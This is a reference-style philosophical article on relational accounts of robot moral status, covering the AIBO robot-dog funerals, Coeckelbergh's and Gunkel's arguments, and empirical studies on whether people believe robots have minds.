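# Relational accounts of robot moral status and the truth of beliefs about robots' minds

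## Moral status, relational accounts and the question of true beliefs

According to relational accounts of robot moral status, whether a robot matters morally depends on how people relate to it, not on whether it is conscious or can feel. Philosophers of technology propose these accounts as an alternative to the more familiar view that only a being with a mind can be wronged. People who relate warmly to robots often speak and act as if the robots had feelings, and they may be mistaken. This raises the question of whether a relation still gives a robot moral status if the people in it are wrong about the robot's mind.

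### The AIBO funerals

Sony sold AIBO, a robot dog, from 1999 to 2006. AIBO is a social robot, which *Social Robots and Society* (Nyholm et al., 2023) uses to mean a robot for interacting with people in interpersonal ways. It walked, wagged its tail, could express six emotions and changed its behaviour over the years in response to its owner. When Sony announced in 2014 that it would no longer support the ageing robots, some owners took this to mean that their dogs would die (Burch, 2018, *In Japan, a Buddhist Funeral Service for Robot Dogs*). A-Fun, a company of former Sony technicians, took over the repairs. Nobody made AIBO parts any more, so A-Fun had to take them from other AIBOs. Its founder, Nobuyuki Norimatsu, did not want to break up dogs that people had treasured without first praying for their souls.

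*Remembering AIBO* (Satō, 2016) describes the first service, held for 17 robots in January 2015 at Kōfuku-ji, a Buddhist temple in Isumi, east of Tokyo. By the April 2018 service, A-Fun had held funerals for about 800 robots, according to *Fido funeral* (Suzuki, 2018). Each dog on the altar wore a tag with its family's name. The priest, Bungen Ōi, chanted a sutra for the souls of the departed. A-Fun's staff then packed the robots into boxes and took them away for parts.

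*In Japan, robot dogs are for life* (Suzuki, 2015) describes Hideko Mori, a 70-year-old who had owned her AIBO for about eight years when it stopped moving. She wrote to a former Sony engineer on the dog's behalf, asking whether it had to die because it could not walk. A-Fun fixed it in two months, and she was glad to see him "back to health". Other owners sent in their dogs with complaints of aching joints.

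This is mental-state attribution, which means describing or treating something as having beliefs, feelings or intentions, whether or not one believes that it has them. The last clause matters because it is hard to tell what the AIBO owners believed. Norimatsu thought that owners feel the dogs have souls "as long as they are with them", but that is only his impression of his customers. Ōi told one reporter that all things have a bit of soul and told another that AIBO is a machine without feelings. The two remarks are compatible. Japanese temples also hold memorial services for worn-out sewing needles, which can have a soul in this sense without having a mind.

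In *Toward an Affective Sense of Life*, the anthropologists White and Katsuno (2021) go further. They write that many owners felt their AIBO had a heart (*kokoro*), but that the robot users they met playfully treated robots as both "artificial" and "alive". They describe the sense that a robot is alive as a capacity people learn, not as a belief. One user explained that he thought his belongings had spirit "because I want to think so". However, their material is weak evidence about what someone like Mori believed, because it comes mostly from Ōi and a few other prominent enthusiasts, and A-Fun's employees outnumbered the owners at the service White attended.

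Suppose that some owners sincerely believed their robot dogs felt pain and affection, and that they were wrong, as most authors would say of any existing robot. Did the dogs still matter morally because of their place in those households? Were the owners right to treat them as if they did? And had the owners lost a companion, or only something they had mistaken for one?

### Moral status and the properties account

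According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, something has moral status if and only if it matters morally for its own sake, even if only a little. An animal, for example, has moral status if there is some moral reason to spare it pain for its own sake, whatever the consequences for anyone else. Many authors call this "moral standing". A moral patient is an entity that has moral status and that people can therefore wrong.

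Not every reason to treat something well comes from its moral status. A child's moral status gives a parent and a stranger the same reason not to kill the child. The parent has a further reason because she is the parent, which adds to her obligations without raising the child's status. There are also reasons to treat something as if it had moral status for the sake of others. Kant, for example, held that people should avoid cruelty to animals because it might lead them to mistreat humans. Philosophers call this kind of duty indirect because it concerns one thing but is owed to someone else.

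A thief who smashed Mori's robot dog, an Aibo, would wrong Mori. If the Aibo has moral status, he would wrong it too. A relational account is therefore harder to state than it first looks. Eight years of companionship plausibly give Mori reasons to look after the dog, as parenthood gives a parent reasons to look after a child. But the account must also explain why the thief has a reason not to smash the dog, for the dog's own sake.

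The properties account gets to such a reason by way of what the entity is like in itself. It reasons in three steps:

1. Having property P is sufficient for moral status S.
2. Entity E has property P.
3. So entity E has moral status S.

If P is sentience, the capacity to feel, and E is a living dog, then the dog has moral status. If E is AIBO instead, step 2 is false, at least on the usual view of what AIBO is. But AIBO might still have moral status on other grounds, because step 1 states only a sufficient condition. Showing that AIBO lacks moral status also requires a necessary condition. In *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, Köhler (2023) formulates one that he thinks the prominent views share, which he calls Orthodoxy: an entity has moral status only if it is capable of having mental states, or belongs to a kind that is. The views differ on which mental states count (consciousness,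 preferences, higher cognitive capacities).

On the properties account, the facts about an entity settle its moral status, whatever people believe. A person who believes that E has P can use that belief to reach step 3, but if the belief is false, the argument fails and the belief gives E no moral status. The account therefore needs no separate argument about true beliefs.

According to *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* (2026), a recent statement of the relational account that Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel developed, people in social situations have always already decided who counts before they "find" in the others the properties that seem to justify the decision. On this account, Mori took Aibo into her home first and discovered its inner life afterwards. Norimatsu's explanation of the funerals fits surprisingly well. He told Suzuki that the service was meant to return the souls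 to the owners and make the robot a machine, whose parts he could then use. A ceremony might change the robot's moral status in this way if that status depended on a relation that the ceremony ended. It could not do so if moral status depended on sentience, because if A-Fun would wrong a robot dog by dismantling it before the service, it would also wrong the dog by dismantling it afterwards.

The reversal leaves open how much the relation depends on the belief. If the belief that the dog has feelings is a by-product of having welcomed it, then it seems harmless that the belief is false. But if the belief helps sustain the relation, an owner who learns the truth may lose the relation, and on a relational account the dog might then lose its moral status.

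### Nyholm's four questions

Nyholm sorts views about whether robots can be moral patients by their central question. Some ask whether robots can have, imitate or symbolise morally relevant properties, and others ask whether moral status depends on how people relate to robots. Philosophers' answers also differ greatly in how much importance they give to an owner's beliefs.

If a robot must actually have a property such as sentience or rationality to have moral status, the owner's belief that it has that property can support its moral status only if the belief is true. Most authors doubt that present robots have such properties, as Nyholm notes, but some, including Thomas Metzinger and Joanna Bryson, think people could build robots with feelings. Bryson takes this possibility as a reason not to build any robot to which people would have obligations.

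John Danaher holds that a robot which consistently behaves like a being with moral status should receive the same consideration, whatever is going on inside it. Carissa Véliz replies that such machines are "moral zombies", without consciousness or feelings, and so cannot be moral patients. On Danaher's view, AIBO's moral status would depend on how closely its behaviour resembles a dog's. AIBO walks, sulks and wags its tail, but its behaviour still falls some way short of a dog's.

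A symbolic account requires even less. Robert Sparrow argues that what people do to robots can represent morally important ideas, so kicking a robot dog reflects badly on the person who kicks it. He also thinks that treating a robot well cannot reflect well on anyone. On this view, the funeral at Kōfuku-ji would not reflect well on the mourners, though smashing the robot dogs might have reflected badly on them. Strictly, this gives people a reason for restraint without giving the robot moral status, because the reason concerns the person's character and what the act expresses. It is hard to see how it could be a reason to spare the dog for its own sake.

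Proponents of the relational view focus on whether people treat robots with moral consideration and welcome them into the moral community, or are disposed to. Nyholm counts Christopher Wareham among them, along with Coeckelbergh and Gunkel. Wareham draws on the Ubuntu idea that people become persons through other persons, and argues that a social robot could become a person in the same way. Janina Loh regards the readiness to treat a robot as a friend as a capability, while critics see it as a shortcoming. Vincent Müller thinks the whole approach is misguided. In his view, mistreating a robot may wrong an owner who is attached to it, but nobody can wrong the robot itself, any more than they can wrong a pencil or a toaster.

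In Nyholm's scheme, having, imitating and symbolising all concern the robot's properties, and for each it is fairly clear whether a false belief about the robot's mind makes a difference. The question is open only for the relational view.

### Three readings of the truth requirement

The truth requirement is the claim that a relation gives a robot moral status only if the beliefs about the robot's mind that the relation rests on are true. People arguing about it can easily be discussing different claims, because "moral status requires true beliefs" might be about whether the status exists, whether a person is justified in granting it, or whether the relation is what it seems to be. This three-way division is this reference's own. Köhler draws part of it in discussing Danaher, where he separates the question of when an entity has moral status from the question of when people have evidence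 that it does.

On the *status reading*, the robot has moral status only if the belief that it has a mind is true. If the belief is false, the robot lacks moral status even if nobody ever discovers the error. A defender of Orthodoxy will accept this because, if the belief is false, AIBO has no mind and therefore, on that view, no moral status. A relational theorist could also accept it, by holding that a relation confers moral status only if it is free of that error. Anyone who thinks that being part of a family is enough for moral status will reject it.

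On the *justification reading*, a person is justified in granting the robot moral status only if the belief is true. Taken literally, this is too strong, because justification requires good evidence, and good evidence can mislead. A driver who brakes at dusk for what looks like a small limping dog has done the right thing on the evidence, even if the dog turns out to be an AIBO. A true belief can also be unjustified. If AIBO really did feel pain in its joints, an owner who believed so merely because she wished to would have no justification for her belief. It is harder to settle what should count as evidence. Tail-wagging is a sign of pleasure in a dog, and Köhler asks whether the ordinary signs of a mind are evidence in the unusual case of a machine. He points out that mistaken beliefs may lead people to do serious wrong to something that has moral status, or to waste concern on something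 that has none.

The *relation reading* holds that friendship, love or companionship with a robot is what it seems to be only if the belief about the robot's mind is true. Robert and Linda Sparrow argue that a relationship can be meaningful only between beings capable of affection and concern for each other. Aimee van Wynsberghe argues that a robot cannot truly reciprocate, so a seemingly reciprocal relationship with one rests on deception. If they are right, and if Mori thought that Aibo was fond of her, she did not have the friendship she thought she had. But she did look after the dog for eight years, worry when it broke down and rejoice when it came home, none of which required Aibo to feel anything.

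Whether a robot has moral status, whether a person is justified in treating it as if it did, and whether the two are friends are separate questions, and their answers can differ even within one household. A small child might grow up with an AIBO robot dog and hear the adults ask each morning how its joints are. She would then have reasonable grounds to think it feels pain. If AIBO feels nothing and Orthodoxy is correct, the dog has no moral status, but the child is justified in treating it as if it did, and the friendship she believes in is one-sided. Her grandmother knows that AIBO is a machine but has made it one of the family. On a relational account that requires only care, the same unfeeling dog has moral status and the grandmother is justified in granting it, though she has no friendship with the dog and does not think she has.

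The relation reading can also decide the status reading, depending on which relation is supposed to ground the status. If it is mutual friendship and the belief about the dog's affection is false, the friendship never existed, and neither did any status that depended on it. If one-sided care is enough, the care is real whether or not the belief is true, so the error does not affect the dog's status. A relational theorist who says only that status comes from "the relation" has not specified which of these she means.

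## How Coeckelbergh and Gunkel derive moral status from relations

Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel reason in four steps. They start by doubting that anyone can know what goes on inside another being. They then turn to the encounter, in which the other being appears to someone in a particular social setting. That person responds to it, perhaps by greeting it or taking care not to knock it over, and only afterwards ascribes to it the properties that seem to justify the response. They agree on this order but describe the encounter differently, and Coeckelbergh has described it in at least three ways since 2010. Beliefs about the robot's mind play a different part in each description, so whether moral status requires those beliefs to be true also depends on the description.

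### From doubt to response

In *The Moral Standing of Machines*, Coeckelbergh (2013) doubts both premises of the properties account. Nobody can observe consciousness or the capacity to suffer directly, so nobody can be certain that a given entity has it. There is also no "Book of Values" where we could look up whether having it is enough for moral status.

In "The Relational Turn", a chapter in Loh and Loh (2023), *Social Robotics and the Good Life*, Gunkel adds that philosophers keep changing their minds about which property matters. When Odysseus came home from Troy and hanged a dozen slave girls, only male heads of household counted morally, and the girls were his to dispose of. Kant required reason, which excluded animals. Peter Singer, following Jeremy Bentham, required the capacity to suffer. Tom Regan required an animal to be the "subject of a life", with wants, beliefs and feelings,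 a test that most animals fail. Gunkel takes this history as a warning about whichever property philosophers choose next. A defender of the properties account can draw the opposite conclusion, because the slave girls could suffer all along, and that seems to explain what Odysseus did wrong better than anything about how he related to them.

Philosophers who agree on which property matters for moral status may still disagree about what that property is. Daniel Dennett imagined trying to build a computer that feels pain and concluded that nobody could, because nobody has settled what pain is. If a robot does seem to have the property, a sceptic can always attribute its behaviour to clever programming, and someone who wants to grant robots moral status can always reply that this is true only of today's machines. Gunkel thinks this leaves any verdict about a robot's mind, positive or negative,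 in doubt.

He therefore turns to how people behave. He cites experiments by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass in which people treated computers much as they treat other people, whatever they knew about the machines, and studies in which people reacted with empathy to the abuse of robots. He concludes that social standing is "a mindless operation". These results are good evidence that people can respond to a machine before making any judgement about its mind, but much weaker evidence that the response gives the machine moral status, since thanking a cash machine does not make it something a person could wrong.

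In the last step, the ascription of properties, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel claim to reverse the order of "is" and "ought". David Hume complained that moral writers move from what is the case to what people ought to do without explaining how one follows from the other. According to *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, the properties account does the same when it moves from what an entity is to how people ought to treat it. The two philosophers propose to derive the "is" from a prior "ought", so that Mori's care for Aibo comes before its fondness for her.

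However, Hume used "derive" to ask which statements support which others, whereas the reversal concerns which thought comes first. A mother may pull her son back from the kerb before she has consciously noticed the lorry, and work out afterwards why she did it, but the lorry was still the reason to pull him back. Nyholm accepts Gunkel's order for a similar reason and still thinks that mental properties matter. To get from the order of people's thoughts to a conclusion about moral status, a relational theorist needs a further premise connecting the response to the status. Each version of the account offers a different one, except perhaps the version from Coeckelbergh's middle period, which may not offer one.

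### Properties as they appear to us

In his 2010 version, Coeckelbergh kept an entity's features as the criteria for moral consideration, but he meant the features that people experience within a concrete relation and the society around it. *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* still relies on this idea to answer critics who say that properties reenter the account. If AIBO seems fond of its owner, its apparent fondness can count, and nobody needs to establish that the fondness is real.

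Coeckelbergh took his relational view from phenomenology, the philosophical study of things as people experience them. On his reading of that tradition, people know objects only as they appear, so moral significance lies in the relation between a robot and its owner rather than in either of them. He did not mean that the robot exists only in the owner's mind. He thought it made no sense to talk about rights for robots in general, and expected at most some obligations towards particular robots in particular relations, weaker than those people have towards each other. He recommended the same approach to pigs, comparing how people relate to them in meat production with how they relate to their pets before asking what kind of animal a pig is.

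Such an appearance does not seem to be a kind of belief, and this matters for the truth requirement. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them and believes they are equal. Coeckelbergh describes something similar among people with robot pets. They usually know very well that the pet is a machine, but they still stroke Paro, a robot seal, and make sure that Pleo, a robot dinosaur, does not fall. On the 2010 version, a robot can therefore receive moral consideration in a household where nobody believes anything false about it.

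This is an advantage, but an appearance can still be wrong, as when the lines look unequal but are the same length. A carpenter who knows this will measure her wood with a ruler and ignore how it looks, so it is unclear why an owner who knows that her robot feels nothing should go by how it looks to her. Coeckelbergh would answer that we have no comparable way to measure minds. He rejects the contrast between one correct way of seeing a robot and mere perceptions of it, and holds that no way of seeing it has priority in advance. The case for relying on appearances therefore depends on the doubt raised in the first step. If people can learn about a robot's mind by other means, the owner has the same reason as the carpenter to ignore appearances.

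Coeckelbergh also allows that some ways of seeing may be better than others, as long as people judge this in particular situations and not from a general theory of properties. It is hard to say what "better" means here. If a way of seeing is better partly because it gets the entity right, then truth is one of the criteria. If getting it right never counts, he has trouble explaining what was wrong with Descartes, who saw animals as machines. He cannot say that Descartes overlooked their pain, but he can say that seeing an animal as a machine closes off other ways of relating to it. That is true, but most people would add that it matters whether those other ways respond to something real in the animal.

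The same robot can also appear differently to different people, which raises the problem of whose experience counts. Aibo appeared unwell to Mori, but a thief might see only plastic with a resale value. If moral consideration depends on the relation between this person and this object, the thief seems to have no reason to spare Aibo for its own sake. An account of moral status has to provide such a reason. On the status reading, then, the 2010 version drops the requirement that the robot has a mind and needs only that it really does appear to someone to have one. This risks giving the robot a moral status that holds only for the people to whom it appears that way.

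### Language, technology and social life

In his 2012 book *Growing Moral Relations*, and again in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, Coeckelbergh puts less weight on the individual. He argues that certain "conditions of possibility" must be in place before anyone can see an entity as having moral status. One is language, since a person who has learned to call a robot "it" and "the machine" will meet it differently from one who calls it "he" and "my companion". Another is social life. If a woman in a nursing home becomes attached to a robot, the staff and other residents may encourage her or disapprove. Technology, religion and the arrangement of living spaces also matter. Coeckelbergh borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's term "form of life" for all these conditions together. On this account, the thief's view of AIBO comes partly from the society in which he learned it, where people regard machines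 as things.

Coeckelbergh warns against treating relations as a new set of facts from which a theorist could read off moral status. Those facts would also be open to doubt, since nobody can be sure which relations have which moral quality. He writes instead that moral status grows as people live with an entity, and that philosophers have only limited influence on the process. When an elderly woman treats her Paro, a robot seal, as a pet or a baby, he thinks the relation needs discussion more than the seal's "moral standing" does. He says that the paper makes no claim about the moral status of robots, and he personally doubts that relations with them will ever have the ethical character of a relation with a true other.

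If one takes him at his word, this version explains how people come to ascribe moral status, rather than deriving that status from relations. A society's beliefs about minds and machines are among the causes, because they make it easy to see a dog as a companion and difficult to see a robot as one. This explanation is compatible with either accepting or rejecting the truth requirement. Similarly, a historian can explain how people in the seventeenth century came to see some of their neighbours as witches without taking a position on whether witches existed.

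Coeckelbergh goes beyond explanation in his reply to Steve Torrance, who objected that the demand for certainty about other minds is part of the Cartesian thinking that the relational account is supposed to replace. Coeckelbergh agrees, and says that people do not need certainty because those who live with an entity already know it. Their knowledge is tacit, meaning that it lies in how they act and they could not easily put it into words. He thinks philosophers should listen to people who have such knowledge of robots.

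This is sensible advice, but it is odd to appeal to knowledge while trying to do without truth, because nobody can know what is false. After eight years, Mori may well have known better than most engineers how Aibo moved when something was wrong with a leg. But she could not have known that it was fond of her unless it was. If the relation supports moral status through what people learn in it, a version of the truth requirement still applies. Coeckelbergh could answer that he allows for "a plurality of truths", so that a robot may truly be a companion to one person and a machine to another. That is plausible for "companion", which describes a role in a person's life, but much less plausible for "in pain".

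### Status created by speech

In 2023 Coeckelbergh went further and argued that people help to create moral status by talking about it. He starts from J. L. Austin's observation that people use some sentences to do things, not merely to describe them. An officiant, for example, marries a couple by pronouncing them married. John Searle turned this into a general account of social facts, with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of paper counts as money in trade because people collectively accept that it does. Coeckelbergh suggests that moral status works similarly. Someone who says that refugees have human rights is also helping to give them those rights and trying to get others to respect them. He takes from Judith Butler the points that people must keep repeating such acts and that the acts include gestures and ceremonies. The AIBO funerals fit this version better than any other,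 since a ceremony can change what a robot dog counts as even if the priest thinks it has no feelings.

Coeckelbergh distinguishes a strong form of the view from a weak one. In the strong form, moral status consists entirely of the social facts that people create by such acts. In the weak form, the acts explain how a society comes to treat something as having moral status, and whether it really has that status is a separate question. He doubts that the weak form is stable, because even the claim that all humans *really* have rights is an attempt to get people to act. He is right that it is, but the claim can also be true or false, just as the warning "The bridge is down" can.

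The weak form leaves the truth requirement intact. On the strong form, the requirement fails as a claim about status, because acceptance creates the status without any prior fact about the robot's mind. Similarly, a banknote keeps its value even if half the people who use it wrongly think the central bank will exchange it for gold. A community's acceptance can also bind people who do not share its attitude, so the strong form can answer the case of the thief, who may see the robot as only plastic, just as a forger may see a banknote as only paper.

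But declarations can also fail. A wedding is void if the groom is already married, even if the guests sincerely believed he was single. If a community grants moral status on the understanding that the recipient can suffer, the grant might likewise be void if the recipient can't. The strong form therefore leaves each community free to adopt the truth requirement or not. Most existing communities arguably have something like it, since people who argue over the moral status of fish usually argue over whether fish feel pain.

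*Is moral status done with words?* (2024) disputes the comparison. It argues that two claims in Coeckelbergh's view are flawed, namely that to make a claim about moral status is to make a declaration, and that a successful declaration establishes the moral status as an institutional fact. One objection is that individual declarations are likely to fail because they do not conform to the conventions of moral discussion. This seems right, because when someone says that a robot has moral status, it is normal to object by asking whether it had any beforehand, whereas nobody objects to an officiant marrying a couple on the grounds that they were not already married.

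In 2013, Coeckelbergh wrote that membership in the moral community cannot simply be "declared or agreed upon" and has to grow. His 2023 position is closer to this than it sounds, because it requires many repeated acts by many people, not a single announcement. Still, his emphasis shifted from why words have so little power over moral status to how much they have.

### Gunkel, Levinas and Jibo

Gunkel starts from Emmanuel Levinas, a twentieth-century French philosopher who held that ethics comes before knowledge. On Levinas's view, the other faces a person and makes a claim on her, and she has to respond before she knows what the other is. In a note to his chapter in Loh and Loh, Gunkel explains that "face" here means an event of facing, not a part of the body or any other property. Levinas had only human beings in mind, but Gunkel removes this restriction, so in principle an animal or a robot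 could also face someone.

Gunkel uses the doubt about other minds differently from Coeckelbergh. Coeckelbergh's early version treats the doubt as a difficulty that a good theory should get around, whereas Gunkel thinks it makes ethics possible. If we could look into another's mind and see what we owed it, we would be applying a rule to an object, which on a Levinasian view is not yet a response to an other.

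*Robot Rights, by David J. Gunkel*, a Times Higher Education review of his 2018 book, lists the four positions he examines: robots cannot have rights and so should not have them; they can and so should; they can but should not; and they cannot but should. Gunkel thinks none of these settles the matter, and he proposes asking whether robots should have rights before asking whether they can. His reason, quoted in an LSE review of the book, is that people experience any other they meet, including a domestic robot, "first and foremost" in relation to themselves.

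Gunkel's example is Jibo, a small home robot that its makers sold as a robot for the family. A promotional video presented a house, a car and a toothbrush as just things, the family as what matters, and Jibo as somewhere in between. Gunkel argues that people who live with such a robot will have to decide whether it is a thing like the toothbrush, someone who matters like a member of the family, or something else.

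Suppose that the robot Jibo turns towards a girl when she comes into the kitchen and greets her by name, and she says good morning back without thinking. Taking Jibo apart would reveal motors, a camera and some software, but on Gunkel's account the family could not learn from these how to treat it. A week later the girl knocks Jibo over and apologises. When her brother laughs at her, she says that Jibo gets upset. She forms this belief about its feelings only after responding to it, to defend what she has already done. If her brother then shows her that the greeting is a routine that matches faces to names, she can no longer defend herself this way, but whatever made her answer Jibo in the first place remains. Gunkel would say that she still faces the question of how to respond to it.

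On this version, the truth requirement does not apply, because it covers only the beliefs on which a relation rests, and the girl's relation to Jibo did not begin with a belief. This result is more radical than Coeckelbergh's, where the robot must at least appear to have some morally relevant feature. But it holds only for how the relation begins. If the girl stops greeting Jibo once she knows about the routine, as some children surely would, then the relation had come to rest on a false belief.

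It is also unclear when something has faced someone. A shopper who brushes against a mannequin may say sorry before she sees what it is. If the mannequin did face her, it had a moral claim on her for about a second, which is hard to take seriously. If it did not, the natural explanation is that she mistook it for a person, which would mean that an encounter must meet some standard of truth to count. Gunkel could say that she must decide how to go on responding once she has looked, but her decision will almost certainly depend on what she has found out.

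He cites experiments to show that the response is mindless, but he also wants people to decide how they respond and to take responsibility for it. Both can be true if the first reaction is automatic and the considered response is not. In that case, the experiments support only the claim about the first reaction, while moral status seems to depend on the considered response. By the time the girl gives that response, she has had time to ask what Jibo is, and it is no longer obvious that she should set the answer aside.

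The Jibo video also fits Coeckelbergh's account better than it fits Levinas. The family had been told what Jibo was before they met it. A company had already called it part of the family, written its greetings and made it turn its head, so language and technology had shaped the encounter in advance, for commercial reasons. In *Machines and the face of ethics*, Toivakainen also argues from Levinas and agrees that people are always already in an ethical world, but he thinks that Gunkel and Lucas Introna distort people's relation to artefacts. One can accept that ethics comes before knowledge between human beings and still deny that a product can face anyone in Levinas's sense.

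Gunkel's later book, *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023), moves away from placing robots in between persons and things. He argues that robots fit neither category, and that the division itself, which Western morality and law have applied to everything, is at fault. *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* puts his position more plainly, as the view that robots' moral and legal standing should depend on the roles they play in human society. This view is easier to apply than the language of faces, because a role is a public fact. Whether Jibo reads to the children every evening does not depend on how it appears to anyone, and the family can be right about that even if they are wrong about Jibo's feelings. But a role does not obviously give anyone a reason to spare the robot for its own sake. A boiler also has an important role in a household. If reading to children counts and heating their bedroom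 does not, Gunkel needs to explain why, and he cannot answer that only reading seems to involve a mind without going back to properties, or at least apparent ones.

### What doubt about other minds supports

The relational argument starts from the premise that nobody can know whether a robot has a mind, and concludes that moral status does not depend on having one. This conclusion requires the further assumption that moral status can depend only on what people can know. Jurors cannot observe the crime, and witnesses may lie to them. Courts use rules of evidence to deal with this uncertainty, but they still treat guilt as a matter of what the defendant did, not how the defendant appears to the jury.

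A relational theorist can reply that morality has to guide people, and that a test nobody can apply cannot guide them. This reply has some force, but it supports only the justification reading, which is about what people should go by. An owner's experience of living with her robot might justify her in treating it as a moral patient without settling whether it is one.

Doubt about whether a robot has a mind can also be a reason for caution. Jeff Sebo argues that an AI system could merit moral consideration if there is a high enough probability that it is sentient, and Coeckelbergh and Gunkel rightly classify this as a properties account. Someone who refuses to kick a robot in case it feels pain assumes that its pain would matter. She would have no reason for caution if the truth about its mind made no difference. Gunkel treats the same doubt as a reason to move away from properties, so the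 doubt alone does not show whether he or Sebo is right.

Once Coeckelbergh gives up the demand for certainty, he also can no longer treat all claims about other minds as equally doubtful. John Basl and Joseph Bowen, whom Gunkel quotes in his chapter in Loh and Loh, point out that an AI system's signs of feeling are poor evidence because someone may have programmed it to show them. Gunkel uses this to support a general scepticism, but the problem is specific to machines. Nobody programmed a living dog to whimper, and its nerves are much like a human's. A reasonable person can be fairly confident that the dog feels pain and that AIBO does not, without solving the problem of other minds.

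Coeckelbergh and Gunkel also make a more ambitious argument. Following Kant, *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing* holds that what a thing is in itself is "forever inaccessible", so whatever people think it is must be something they have projected onto it. If this is true, it is true of everything, including toothbrushes and the roles that robots play in households, so it cannot be a reason to prefer relations to properties. Kant also distinguished appearance from illusion. A straight stick looks bent in water, but people can find out that it is straight without access to things in themselves. They may be able to find out in the same ordinary way that a robot which looks hurt is not.

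A cautious owner and a relational owner may behave alike for years. Both will refuse to let A-Fun take their AIBO apart. If somebody produced convincing evidence that AIBO feels nothing, the cautious owner would lose her reason for refusing, but the relational owner would keep hers as long as her relation to the dog continued.

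## Whether people believe that robots have minds

The truth requirement applies only where a relation depends on a belief about the robot's mind. An owner who tells visitors that her AIBO is sulking may believe that it has moods, or she may be speaking figuratively, as sailors do when they call the sea angry. If she believes nothing about its moods, she cannot be wrong about them. Many studies show that people describe robots as thinking, wanting and feeling, but far fewer show whether people believe these descriptions.

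### Describing a mind and believing in one

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. Most viewers described the shapes as characters who chased, bullied and escaped one another, though presumably none of them thought that a triangle could be angry.

Daniel Dennett's theory of the intentional stance explains why this way of talking is useful. People can predict what a thing will do from the laws of physics, or from knowing what someone designed it to do, but neither method helps most people who play chess against a computer. A player does better to take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer wants to win, working out what it must "know" about the board, and expecting the move that a rational opponent would choose. When Dennett introduced the idea, he wrote that calling something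 an intentional system does not imply that it really has beliefs and desires, only that people can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing them. A player can therefore take the intentional stance towards a computer without believing that it has a mind.

Dennett later defended the stronger view that having beliefs is nothing more than behaving in ways that the intentional stance reliably predicts. If he is right, "it wants my queen" may be literally true of a chess computer, and many remarks about robots would be true in the same sense. Beliefs about what a robot wants would then easily meet the truth requirement. The view would help much less with beliefs about pain, because someone who asks whether AIBO's joints hurt usually wants to know whether AIBO feels anything, and she cannot learn that from being able to predict its limp.

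Many researchers who study how people interact with robots think a person can attribute a mental state to a robot without taking a view on whether the state is real. Edoardo Datteri, a philosopher of science, disagrees. He defines attributing a mental state to a robot as believing that the robot has it, and argues that although people can speak loosely, there is no loose way to believe something. *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?* (Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, uses his definition. The dispute is partly about the word "attribution", since both sides accept that people sometimes call a robot happy without believing that it is. If the word covers how people talk about and treat robots as well as what they believe, the useful part of Datteri's work is his list of possible explanations for such talk. For example, someone who sees the robot dog AIBO turn towards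 its pink ball might say, "He wants his ball."

| Stance | What lies behind the remark |
|---|---|
| Realism | The speaker believes that AIBO really wants the ball. |
| Eliminativism | She believes that AIBO wants nothing, and has some other reason for saying so, such as pleasing a child. |
| Reductionism | She believes that AIBO is in a non-mental state that makes the remark apt, such as having detected something pink and started a chasing routine. |
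| Fictionalism | She believes that AIBO wants the ball in a story or game that she is taking part in. |
| Agnosticism | She has no belief about it either way. |
| Instrumentalism | She decides to assume that AIBO wants the ball, because this helps her predict where it will go. |

Datteri calls all the alternatives to realism "non-realism", but he treats instrumentalism separately because it is a decision rather than a belief. A barrister may proceed on the assumption that her client is innocent, whatever she believes. Philosophers call this accepting a claim rather than believing it. Instrumentalism can accompany any of the other stances, including realism. Eliminativism often accompanies reductionism and fictionalism, since a person who treats AIBO's desire as part of a game will usually also think that AIBO has no desires.

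If AIBO has no mind, only the realist is wrong about it. But all six speakers use the same words, and they might all roll the ball towards the dog. A researcher who records only what people say and do around a robot therefore cannot tell how many of them are mistaken.

### Answers to direct questions

Thellman and colleagues asked 66 Swedish-speaking adults, a convenience sample with a median age of 27, to choose between three statements about today's robots. Forty-seven (71 per cent) chose the statement that robots lack genuine thoughts and intentions, three (5 per cent) chose the statement that robots have thoughts and intentions, and 16 (24 per cent) said that they did not know. Those who chose the first statement mostly explained that robots follow programs or lack biology or consciousness. The three who chose the second said that it depended on how one defines thinking. It is not clear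 that they were mistaken, because a robot that plans a route does think on a generous definition.

When Thellman and colleagues asked whether robots *can* have thoughts and intentions, including robots not yet built, the number of realists rose to 12 and the number of denials fell to 34. Participants then rated 15 statements about thinking, such as "Insects can think", and answered the question about robots in principle again. Sixty of the 66 gave the same answer as before. Thellman and colleagues suggest that the answers were more like beliefs, which people do not change at will, than like assumptions adopted for a purpose. But people who answer the same question twice within a few minutes may also just want to be consistent, and the researchers admit that the reflection was short and generic. They also asked about thoughts and intentions to avoid bringing in feelings, so their figures don't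 show how many participants thought that a robot could suffer.

Koban and Banks (2023), in *It feels, therefore it is*, found that far more people said a robot had a mind. They reanalysed six earlier studies with a total of 967 participants, who had met or watched a humanoid robot called Ray. Ray took psychological tests, played games, or behaved morally, immorally or ambiguously. Participants then rated 20 statements about Ray's capacities from 1 to 7 and answered yes or no to whether it had a mind. In five of the studies, between 38 and 56 per cent said yes. The published table gives 70 per cent for the remaining study, but that study's regression implies about 30 per cent, so the table probably swaps the two answers. With either figure, roughly half of all participants said that Ray had a mind.

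The difference between 5 per cent and about half is too large to attribute to chance, but it has several possible explanations. The Swedish participants could say that they did not know, whereas Ray's audience had to choose. Having "a mind" is also vaguer than having thoughts and intentions. Ray's audience had just seen a particular robot respond to events, while the Swedes were thinking about robots in general. A hidden person was choosing Ray's responses from a prepared set, so some participants may have correctly noticed signs of intelligence but wrongly attributed them to the robot.

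Koban and Banks mainly wanted to know which perceived capacities predicted a yes. They sorted the ratings into three groups: feeling emotions and sensations, perceiving and acting in the world, and social and moral understanding. Feeling was the strongest predictor. Each extra point on that scale multiplied the odds of a yes by 1.76, with the other two ratings held constant. A participant equally likely to say yes or no would have about a 64 per cent chance of saying yes if she rated Ray's capacity to feel one point higher. The factor for perceiving and acting was 1.40. Social and moral understanding made no significant difference.

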